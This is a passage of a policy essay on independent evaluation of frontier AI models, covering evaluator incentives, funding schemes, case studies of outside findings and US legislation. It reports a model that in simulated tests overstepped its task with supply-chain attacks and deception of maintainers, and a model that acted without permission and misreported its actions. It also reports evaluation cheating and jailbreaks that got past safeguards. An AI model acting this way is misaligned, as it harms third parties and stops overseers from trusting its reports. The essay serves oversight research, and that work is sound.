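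The experiment also shows the limits of accreditation. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* argues that letting developers choose their own assessors gives them leverage over the findings, even with conflict-of-interest rules, and calls accreditation the standard solution. Koivula and Tlaie want assessors to rotate between companies after a set period. Gujarat already had both accreditation and rotation, and its auditors still filed those false reports. Accreditation can keep out incompetent evaluators, but an accredited evaluator still has a reason to please a client that can replace it.

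Some of this is hard to copy in AI. Two people who measure the same chimney with the same equipment should get similar readings, but the result of an AI test can also depend on the tester's skill. If Rowan gets Larch to break into 2 networks and a second evaluator gets it to break into 9, Rowan may have been dishonest or just less skilled. Either way, the public learns that the first finding was too low, but it would be unfair to cut Rowan's pay over one such difference.

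The numbers are also much smaller. In the earlier example, 14 models a year went on to a full evaluation. Repeating 20 per cent of those evaluations would mean about three a year, so Rowan might go several years without a check. A rule for AI should probably require a second evaluation of every flagship model.

### Enron, the 737 MAX and PIP

Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in December 2001 after hiding huge debts. In the previous year, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million from the audit and another $27 million from consulting and other work. Koivula and Tlaie describe Andersen as ignoring problems rather than risking upsetting a valuable client. In 2002, Congress barred auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Kalkar and colleagues propose the same rule for AI evaluators, which would prevent an evaluator that found a fault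 in Larch from selling Alder the repair.

Congress let companies keep paying their own auditors, and it rejected compulsory rotation of auditors, which three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission had supported. Fees can distort judgement without outright fraud. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies probably had more business at stake.

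AI evaluation has almost the same problem, and it may be worse. Enron's bankruptcy exposed Andersen's poor auditing. But if Rowan misses a capability and no user discovers it, nobody learns that Rowan did poor work, so Rowan has less reason to fear for its reputation.

The Boeing 737 MAX crashed twice, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because of bad data from a single sensor. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, had delegated much of the work to Boeing employees acting on its behalf. This was practical because Boeing had far more engineers and knew the aircraft best. But Boeing made the software considerably more powerful during development, and key FAA officials did not know.

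An AI regulator would be short of staff in the same way and just as tempted to delegate. Alder could still run many of the tests while an outsider judges the results, but the 737 MAX shows that the outsider would need to be able to run its own tests and be told promptly of any change to the model. Prompt notice matters more in AI than in aviation because a developer can alter a model in an afternoon.

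Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, spent years filling breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. A German certifier, TÜV Rheinland, regularly inspected PIP's quality controls, but it announced its visits, and PIP hid the evidence. French health inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, by which time hundreds of thousands of women had the implants. The EU's highest court later ruled that certifiers had no general duty to test devices or make surprise visits, though EU law now requires such visits.

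Koivula and Tlaie present the TÜV inspection organisations as a model for AI. These organisations began after a boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865 and a group of business owners founded an association to inspect boilers. A boiler inspector examines the boiler itself, whereas TÜV Rheinland, which certified the breast implant maker PIP, mostly examined the company's procedures and records. A certifier with no financial interest in PIP could also have missed its use of unapproved silicone.

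The lesson applies most directly to audits of an AI company's paperwork, such as those in the Illinois law. An evaluator who tests Larch directly is much harder to fool, though Alder could still hand over a weaker version than the one it sells. A surprise test of the model that customers are using would catch that.

### Government evaluators

Government evaluators don't depend on Alder for fees or future jobs, although some of their staff may want to work there. In November 2024, the American and British institutes published their first joint evaluation, of an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*, the institutes reported that jailbreaks could make the model give answers that its safeguards should have blocked. Neither institute stood to lose money by publishing that, but both needed Anthropic's cooperation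 to test its next model, because the arrangements were voluntary.

But governments have interests of their own. The Trump administration renamed the American institute CAISI in 2025, dropping the word "safety", so a change of government can change which questions an evaluator asks. CAISI's finding that DeepSeek's models were easy to hijack may well be right, but an American agency that tests a Chinese competitor is not a neutral party. Readers abroad would have more reason to believe the finding if an institute from another country had replicated it.

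Secrecy is a bigger problem at the NSA. The Federation of American Scientists objects that, under Executive Order 14409, the agency's director both helps set the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it. Nobody outside the process has both the expertise and the access to catch a mistake. The federation proposes using federally funded research centres as assessors, which would address this while leaving the final decision to officials with security clearances. The government already approves cloud services for federal use in a similar way.

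The centres don't depend on developers for money, because their contracts restrict outside work. But under this proposal they would depend on the Defense Department, which is also a customer for AI. They would probably be good at catching the NSA's technical mistakes, but would be less likely to resist a department that badly wanted a particular answer.

The strongest argument against letting the government make these findings is that officials may use them to reward or punish companies. After the government's treatment of Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer of 2026, a developer could reasonably wonder whether an adverse finding was really about its model. The government can reduce this suspicion by having a research centre sign its finding before any official decides what to do about it. An official who wants to punish Alder must then either persuade the centre to change the finding or openly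 go against it.

Regulators can also come to see things as the industry does, which economists call capture. In AI this could happen quickly, because the institutes recruit from the same small group of specialists as the developers. A ban on joining a developer for, say, two years after leaving an institute would help but would also put off some of the best candidates. A shorter ban, combined with a rule that staff stop working on a company's models once they start talking to it about a job, seems a better compromise.

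### Non-profits and commercial firms

METR is the best-known non-profit evaluator. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that it relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations. However, companies give it access to models and free tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. Critics, including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

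It is fair to ask about those ties, and METR could answer part of the criticism by publishing which large donors hold shares in AI companies. Its record also matters. In February 2026, Anthropic published a Risk Report arguing that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR published that conclusion even though it needs to test Anthropic's models. One critical review doesn't prove that METR would always be so frank, but it is better evidence of independence than METR saying it is independent.

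METR's main weakness is that it needs access, which developers can withdraw. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. Some researchers have therefore called for a "safe harbour" that would legally protect evaluators who act in good faith. Some organisations depend less on developers. In a discussion of *notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a commenter speaking for Redwood Research wrote that losing official relationships with developers would be a "bummer" but would not threaten Redwood's existence.

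The industry would prefer to keep control over outside assessment. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), which describes its member companies' practices, presents outside assessment as a supplement to internal teams' work "where appropriate". That leaves each developer to decide when to use it.

Private evaluators lack security clearances, which is a reason to give some of their staff clearances or to leave classified tests to the research centres. It doesn't disqualify them from testing whether Larch can help a novice in a laboratory.

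Commercial firms can afford to hire large teams, but they also have the most clients, and their ties to AI developers can change quickly. In February 2025, the American institute named Scale AI, which sells training data to developers, as its first outside evaluator. That June, Meta agreed to pay about $14 billion for a non-voting stake of 49 per cent in Scale, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead AI work at Meta.

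AEF-1's rule on shares would not have covered Meta's 49 per cent non-voting stake in Scale, because it applies to evaluators' staff who own part of a developer, not to developers who own part of an evaluator. The researchers' letter says AI companies should not "own or govern" evaluators in substance, but Meta's lawyers could argue that the stake does neither. The letter's condition on evaluators' other business is the most useful here. It would have excluded Scale from the start, because Scale was already selling data to companies whose models it might have to judge.

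A regulator should cancel an evaluator's status automatically if any developer buys a stake in it. This would also benefit developers. OpenAI, for example, would have good reason not to give an unreleased model to an evaluator that a competitor half owns.

### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators work inside a developer, usually in its offices, with roughly the same access as its own staff. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) dates the first case to March 2026, when a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. Testing Larch from outside would never reveal such weaknesses in Alder's internal systems.

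In September, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host embedded evaluators. Anthropic has begun to do so, announcing on 15 October that it had given six METR employees office space, company computers and access broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

The terms protect the evaluators' independence fairly well. According to Clubic's French report *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes and can black out only narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and legally privileged material. If METR thinks Anthropic has removed too much, it can say so publicly without revealing the removed material. METR also keeps the six evaluators apart from colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

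It is less clear whether OpenAI has kept its promise. Its November agreement with four outside groups could be very useful, but it gives them access only as each assessment requires, which is narrower than the standing, employee-like access OpenAI's chief executive promised.

Anthropic's other main partner, the consulting company Accenture, meets far fewer of the conditions. Anthropic pays it directly, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the work over five years, The Straits Times reports. They were already business partners, having set up a joint group in December 2025 to help Accenture's clients use Claude. This looks a lot like Andersen's position at Enron. Anthropic says the work was too urgent to wait for a better arrangement, and that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources.

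Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank can't choose its examiners or dismiss them. Anthropic invited both METR and Accenture, and no law requires it to keep either.

Kalkar and colleagues worry that embedding will make evaluation on the developers' terms seem normal. Evaluators who work beside a developer's staff for months may also become reluctant to criticise them. Duflo and colleagues cite psychologists who suggest that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The experiment in Gujarat showed that better incentives can still improve auditors' reports, but those auditors spent only about a day at each plant in each of three seasons. An evaluation organisation could stay embedded while moving each evaluator to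 another company every year or so, although each replacement would need time to learn how Alder works.

A dispute in November showed that a developer's control over publication can make outside findings harder to check. METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, based on roughly 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with staff. This project was separate from the embedded team. Anthropic's redactions limited how far METR could share its more detailed estimates. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

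Both reasons are plausible. But Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and outsiders can't tell whether that influenced what it removed. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators state whether any redaction is material to a report's conclusions, which would take almost no effort. Letting a government institute read the full text would be a stronger safeguard.

Charnock and colleagues also want evaluators to publish detailed reports at least quarterly and take serious unresolved concerns to the company's board. If Alder refuses a request for information, it should have to give the evaluator a specific reason. A developer could agree to all of this voluntarily, but only a law could stop it from backing out later.

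The table compares the candidates on the conditions that separate them most clearly.

| Evaluator | Who pays | Who can stop it from testing a model | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI and CAISI | Taxpayers | The developer, while testing is voluntary | National and political interests |
| NSA | Taxpayers | The developer, while testing is voluntary | Outsiders can't check classified findings |
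| Federally funded research centres, as proposed | Taxpayers | The developer, while testing is voluntary | Dependence on the Defense Department |
| METR at Anthropic | Donors, with free access and tokens from developers | Anthropic | It needs Anthropic's continued goodwill |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Fees and other business with Anthropic |
| Scale AI after June 2025 | Its clients, including developers | The developer, while testing is voluntary | Meta owns almost half |

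No candidate is independent of both the developers and the government. For an important negative finding, two evaluators with different weaknesses would be more convincing than one. If METR and UK AISI both failed to get Larch to break into a network, it would be hard to blame both failures on Anthropic's investors or on British politics, though both evaluators could still have missed the same technique.

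### Levies, pools and lotteries

A company can pay for an evaluation without choosing the evaluator. Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund to which each leading developer would contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million at 2025 levels. An independent non-profit would run the fund and use it to pay assessors that the non-profit selects.

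Five such developers would together pay the fund between $50 million and $250 million a year. The 14 full evaluations in the earlier example would cost at least $14 million at AAL-2, so the fund could pay to run each one twice.

A voluntary pool is weak because a company can leave it. If Alder dislikes a finding about Larch, it can skip next year's contribution without having to attack the evaluator. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum could provide the first money, but the forum represents the companies under assessment. Kalkar and colleagues describe a similar problem at Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what users may post. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust, but the board still relies on Meta to add more.

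A compulsory levy removes that option. The board that has overseen American auditors since the Enron scandal collects fees from public companies and can take legal action against those that don't pay. Drug companies have paid fees towards the review of their products since 1992, but they still have some influence, because Congress renews the fees every five years after the regulator negotiates with the industry over how quickly it will review applications. A levy for AI should therefore be permanent, or at least be renewed on terms that developers don't help to write.

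Kalkar and colleagues want one body to decide which evaluators are qualified and a separately governed administrator to assign and pay them from a fund that no developer or evaluator helps run. The administrator would pay evaluators for completing stages of the work, whatever they conclude. Part of the money would be reserved for repeating evaluations, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block a repeat.

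In Britain, the financial regulator can order a firm to pay for a review by an outside expert. Either the regulator or the firm appoints the expert, but only an appointment by the regulator would have solved Rowan's problem.

The administrator could choose evaluators by lottery, as the researchers did in Gujarat. They had more than 30 audit firms to draw from, whereas perhaps three teams would be qualified to test Larch's hacking ability. If one of those three is lenient, Alder has a one in three chance of getting it. If the administrator draws two teams instead, at least one won't be lenient. Where the first team got Larch to break into a network, the second could confirm the result with a recording and a quick rerun, then spend the rest of its time on the networks where Larch had failed.

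## Have outside findings changed what developers release?

Outside findings have led developers to strengthen safeguards and have given the public information that developers left out of their announcements. These findings have rarely stopped a release. The clearest exception is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic withdrew in June 2026 after researchers at Amazon got past its safeguards. By then the model had been on sale for three days, and it took a government order to remove it.

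### The Belfer Center's count

The broadest evidence comes from *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper and three co-authors published at Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026. They collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published on frontier models between March 2023 and August 2026, then looked for public evidence that anyone had acted on the reports.

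The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings. The researchers classified 211 of these as adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might be a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks. Of the findings they examined for company responses, 179 met their criteria for significant risk. They counted a company's action as a response only if it was specific (such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access) and proportionate to the risk, and if the company publicly documented it and explicitly attributed it to the finding. They found no such response for 154 of the 179 findings, or 86 per cent.

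This definition is demanding. Suppose Rowan reports that users can get past Larch's filter by disguising a hacking request as routine maintenance. Alder retrains the filter but announces only that it has "improved safeguards after outside testing". The researchers would probably have to record that as no response, because Alder didn't say what it changed or whose finding prompted the change.

So companies may have ignored fewer than 86 per cent of the warnings, because they may have fixed some problems without announcing it. If they did this for half of those 154 problems, they would have acted on 102 of the 179, or 57 per cent. Public evidence can't show whether the actual figure is closer to 14 per cent or 57 per cent, or even higher. The sample also leaves out findings that evaluators shared with developers privately and never published, which probably include many of the problems that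 were easiest to fix before a release. On the other hand, a company can announce a specific fix that doesn't work.

Governments seem to have done little in response to outside findings either. The Belfer Center researchers found that 40 of the 211 adverse findings had some documented effect on policy, but only one led to binding action. After comparing AI evaluation with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, they suggest formal mechanisms for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up. A duty to reply would be the least demanding of these. If Alder had to state within 30 days what it had done about each finding, researchers could at least count its answers instead of searching its announcements.

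### Safeguards changed before launch

In September 2025, Anthropic described a case that such a count can easily miss. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, CAISI and UK AISI tested early versions of the classifiers that block dangerous requests to those models. The testers found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards for a whole class of harmful requests. Anthropic said it redesigned the safeguards instead of just blocking that method.

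Here an outside finding changed what Anthropic released, although the account is Anthropic's own. OpenAI also says that it used internal and external testers to find and fix jailbreaks in Astra, and its system card describes retesting the model against jailbreaks from earlier rounds. This description is too general to show which fixes came from outside findings.

Unsurprisingly, the best examples involve safeguards. Alder can retrain a filter in days and still launch roughly on time, and a better filter makes Larch easier to sell. If an evaluator instead finds that Larch is dangerously good at hacking or ignores limits on what it may do, Alder may have to retrain the model itself. Outside findings therefore seem most likely to change a release when the developer can act on them with little delay or expense.

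### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams had by then spent thousands of hours in total attacking the model's safeguards, and none of them had found a universal jailbreak.

Researchers at Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and sells access to its models, used prompts that got Fable to identify several software flaws. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The Wall Street Journal reported that the researchers had told American officials about this, according to eWeek's *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide*.

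The Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release* reports that the export controls followed on 12 June, in a letter signed by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Anthropic couldn't check in real time which customers were foreign nationals, so it switched off both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone.

Anthropic then trained a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The government lifted its controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day after an absence of about 18 days. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding.

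The Amazon finding therefore both stopped a release and changed it, but it may not have justified either. Anthropic says every model it tried, including the much less capable Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code. If so, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get elsewhere. Anthropic also warned that if governments recalled models over narrow jailbreaks, new releases would essentially stop across the industry, because every developer's safeguards are vulnerable to them. Anthropic had an interest in making the finding look minor, but it says the government's letter gave no specific details of the concern, which makes it hard to weigh the two sides' evidence.

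A comparison with weaker models would have made the finding much more useful. Anthropic has since proposed rating jailbreaks by four criteria:

- how far they take a user beyond existing tools
- how many different tasks they work for
- how much effort it takes to turn them into an attack
- how easily somebody else could obtain them

Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion. An evaluator could have checked this by running the same prompts on a few older models before officials made any decisions.

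### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI launched Astra despite an outside warning. UK AISI had tested whether a pre-release version of the model would attack targets outside the task. In these simulated hacking tests, earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident.

Without being asked, Astra sometimes attempted a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker hides malicious code in software that other people install. It offered malicious code to a simulated open-source project, invented identities to deceive the project's developers, and made honest contributions first to win their trust. Other AI models simulated all the tools and responses, so no real project was at risk.

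OpenAI's system card reports this behaviour in 60 of 499 samples, or 12 per cent, when the instructions didn't mention internet access. The figure fell to 2 in 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. UK AISI published its own account on 28 September, which found that Astra was more likely to carry out such attacks than the older GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

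The comparison with Sol matters because OpenAI had presented Astra as the better-behaved model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied the launch on 3 September, describes Astra as stronger at "staying within its authorized scope" and doesn't mention UK AISI's result. The security company Socket pointed out in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that the launch announcement had left out the result. The much longer system card included the 60 samples, but readers had to wait 25 days for UK AISI to report publicly that Astra did this more often than earlier OpenAI models.

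OpenAI had evidence for its claim from one of its own tests, in which it planted an unauthorised target near some extremely difficult hacking problems. Sol mounted a substantial attack on that target in 55.4 per cent of runs at its highest reasoning setting, while Astra never did. Both tests measure whether a model stays within its task, yet they rank the two models in opposite orders. Perhaps Astra has learned to leave nearby infrastructure alone but not distant software projects. Or perhaps it attacked in UK AISI's test because it suspected a simulation. UK AISI says that Astra often considered whether it was in a simulation, and that the test's results would be notably weaker evidence about the real world if Astra attacked only when it had correctly recognised one.

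Releasing Astra may still have been reasonable. The attacks almost stopped when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, and OpenAI added monitoring for misaligned behaviour whenever outside users have Astra use tools. But OpenAI attributes that monitoring to its experience using Astra internally, not to UK AISI's tests. The finding's clearest effect was to inform the public. Anyone who lets Astra work unattended now has a good reason to state explicitly which systems it must leave alone.

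*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside evaluator Irregular, found that the model exploited several previously unknown flaws that Sol had not identified, some of them in widely used software. But Astra failed most of the medium and hard challenges, and neither model solved any in the most difficult group. These results broadly support OpenAI's view that Astra was a large step up, and they also show some of its limits.

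### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's own tests did stop the next release. The company had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had cancelled the launch. The model sometimes carried on without asking permission, used external tools when that was unsafe, and misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Mint. The model had become less likely to slack off on difficult tasks, but OpenAI had to balance that persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions.

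This is strong evidence that a developer will sometimes stop its own product. But OpenAI was under pressure at the time. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures* reports that Florida's attorney general had asked a court to bar the company from deploying new models without external safety verification.

An outside finding might not have changed the decision, but it could have shown what standard a model had to meet for release. Jain said that GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the evaluations were not named. If OpenAI's rule is that a new model must not behave worse than the last one, GPT-6 Astra met it on OpenAI's tests and failed it on UK AISI's. OpenAI may have had a good reason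 to give its own tests more weight, but outsiders can't judge that without knowing the rule.

Publishing GPT-6.1's results would also help people check its replacement, GPT-6.2. By December, the testing company Gray Swan had found that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated to get a high score in only 0.8 per cent of cases, the lowest rate of any model it tested, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*. That is encouraging, but cheating on a task is different from acting without permission or lying about it afterwards. An evaluator with GPT-6.1's results on the two unnamed tests could repeat the tests on GPT-6.2 and say whether OpenAI had fixed the faults that stopped the earlier release.

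### Who chooses what to test

The published record is also selective, because developers decide much of what outsiders test before a launch and how the results appear. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* mapped 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that 68 per cent were internal. The same few outside evaluators appeared repeatedly, and in some cases the developers helped to fund them. The Future of Life Institute reports that some evaluators may publish only after the company has reviewed and possibly redacted their work, and that in other cases the company summarises the findings itself.

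Readers can learn even less about an evaluation that never happened. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September, each in partnership with the developer, but none of GPT-6 Astra, which came out between them. METR may have been too busy, or it may not have agreed terms with OpenAI, but someone who reads only the published reports can't tell. METR did evaluate DeepSeek and Qwen models without the companies' involvement, which is much easier when a developer lets anyone download its models.

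Secret tests avoid some of this selection. In spring 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without the developers' knowledge. All four resisted at first, but in less than 12 hours on each, investigators got past the safeguards and obtained information that could help someone plan an attack, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*.

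The GAO acknowledged that it had run too few trials to reach statistical significance or compare the products, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*. It also didn't measure whether the chatbots were faster than an ordinary internet search, so its result is stronger evidence of weak safeguards than of how much the models help an attacker.

All four companies told the GAO that they were strengthening their safeguards. OpenAI also took the requests behind 325 of the responses and reran them on GPT-6 Astra, which it said generally refused more often and offered safer alternatives. No independent party verified this claim, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks*. The GAO published its report in November, months after the tests. Covert testing of products on sale can expose problems that a developer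 would rather not publicise, but only after people have started using the model.

### When a passed test adds to the danger

A passed test gives false assurance when people conclude more from it than it shows. Before Fable's launch, testers had found no universal jailbreak in thousands of hours of testing. Somebody who heard only that might have assumed that nobody would get past the safeguards, but Amazon's researchers did within days. Anthropic had said at launch that no model could probably be made fully resistant to jailbreaks, but people forget a caveat like that more easily than an impressive number.

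OpenAI gives a similar warning about Astra's perfect score on the planted target. On 9 September, six days after the launch, it expanded the system card's discussion of limitations to stress that seeing no failures in a test doesn't show that a model is reliable elsewhere. That sentence would have been better in the launch summary, next to the claim that Astra was better at staying within its scope.

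A mistaken pass does the most harm when it leads a developer to relax its safeguards. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that Larch can break into well-defended networks, and Alder's monitoring would stop four out of five serious attempts to use it that way. The chance that Larch has the ability and a given serious attempt gets past the monitoring is then 30 per cent × 1/5, or 6 per cent.

Now Rowan tests Larch with a method that detects the ability in 60 per cent of the models that have it and never gives a false alarm. Larch passes. The probability that it has the ability falls to

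(0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7) ≈ 15 per cent.

Rowan's honest work has roughly halved the uncertainty. But if Alder switches off the monitoring because Larch passed, the chance that Larch has the ability and nothing stops the attempt rises from 6 per cent to 15 per cent. Alder could drop the monitoring without leaving the public worse off than if nobody had tested Larch only if Rowan's test detected the ability in at least 85 per cent of the models that have it.

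## Should release wait for the finding?

If a developer plans to publish a model's weights, release should wait for the finding, because nobody can take the weights back. If the model will run only on the developer's own servers, waiting about a month, with a firm deadline, seems worthwhile, but only for questions that a test can answer in that time. Evaluators could learn a lot in a month about how well Larch can hack, but they probably still wouldn't know whether it helps novices in biology, so Alder might as well apply the safeguards without waiting for that answer.

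### The American proposals

Three of the proposals before Congress would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it set up tests of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) judges the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three.

The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test each model before anyone used it, internally or externally. The commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published a discussion draft on 2 December 2026. Maloy is a Republican, and the other two proposals currently have no Republican sponsors. The bill would also impose civil penalties and let states adopt stronger rules, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*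 (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing scheme requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Private verification organisations would do the testing. Targeted News Service carried Schiff's announcement that he was introducing the bill on 3 December.

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. As introduced in July by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, it requires a developer to publish a report on a new or substantially modified model by the time it deploys the model, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) explains in a defence of the bill that licensed private verifiers would judge whether the largest developers' safety frameworks are adequate,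 and that the Commerce Department would step in only if a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The verifiers' review would be closer to an audit than to a finding about a model.

In November, Trahan published a summary of a revised bill without Obernolte, who had not formally joined it by early December. The July bill would have stopped states from adding their own rules on audits and incident reports, but the revision would keep state laws that offer stronger protections. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported on 26 November that the revised text had not yet been released.

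The table adds three other proposals: the American AI Security Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler; Hawley and Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from September 2025; and a draft from Anthropic. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) lists the Hawley and Blumenthal bill as proposed but not enacted.

| Proposal | Status | Evaluator | Timing | Power to block | If the evaluator is late |
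|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Senate bill, December 2026 | Private verification organisations | Before release | Regulator can refuse approval | Model waits |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft, December 2026 | Government staff inside the company | Before internal or external deployment | Commerce secretary can block release | Model probably waits |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Summary, November 2026; original in the House | Private verification organisations | Developer reports by the time of release (July version) | Government can block a dangerous model | Release probably goes ahead |
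| American AI Security Act | House bill, November 2026 | NSA | 30 days before release, plus up to 30 more | Release waits during the review | Release goes ahead |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Senate bill, September 2025 | Energy Department | Before release | No sale without taking part in testing | Model probably waits |
| Anthropic's draft | Company proposal | Registered evaluators | No approval needed before release | Only a court can halt a model | Release probably goes ahead |

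The last column mostly depends on who has to act. A slow evaluation delays the release if the developer needs permission, but the release can go ahead without the finding if the government has to intervene to stop it.

Some proposals are more drastic. Representative Pramila Jayapal wants to require AI companies to obtain a public charter and high-risk systems to get federal approval after tests in isolated government facilities. Her plan is a framework and not yet a bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities.

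None of these is close to becoming law. Bills lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, so sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will then hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats. If every member votes, Democrats would still need about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators to override a veto by President Trump, who has opposed most measures that could slow the industry. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into a final law.

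California may act sooner. Its governor has recommended that the state put major developers under continuous outside evaluation and give itself the power to shut down a model in an emergency. The legislature returns on 7 December, according to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*.

### An agency or a court

Anthropic's preference for a court is understandable. The government took two of its models off the market in June 2026, and a judge would at least make officials show their evidence. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, but that its evaluations had little influence on the decision. In August, five Democratic senators complained in a letter about unpredictable oversight and opaque standards (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026).

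But if only a court can stop a release, the government bears the burden of proof. A court could stop the release of a model that evaluators had seen hack into a bank's systems, but rarely one whose capabilities they were unsure about.

The June draft that became the FRONTIER Act similarly let a state or federal attorney general ask a court to block a product that a verifier thought too dangerous to release, according to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*.

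A better compromise would let the regulator block a release for 30 days based on a written finding. It would then have to persuade a court to extend the block. A bad decision would delay Alder by a month at most, and the regulator would not have to prove its case before the tests were finished.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since gone further than the company's draft appears to go. On 30 November he outlined legislation that includes independent testing and government authority to block unsafe models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

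### What a 30-day wait costs

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the lead on its index of model capabilities changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026. The median leader stayed in first place for 49 days. A 30-day review would take up about 60 per cent of that time.

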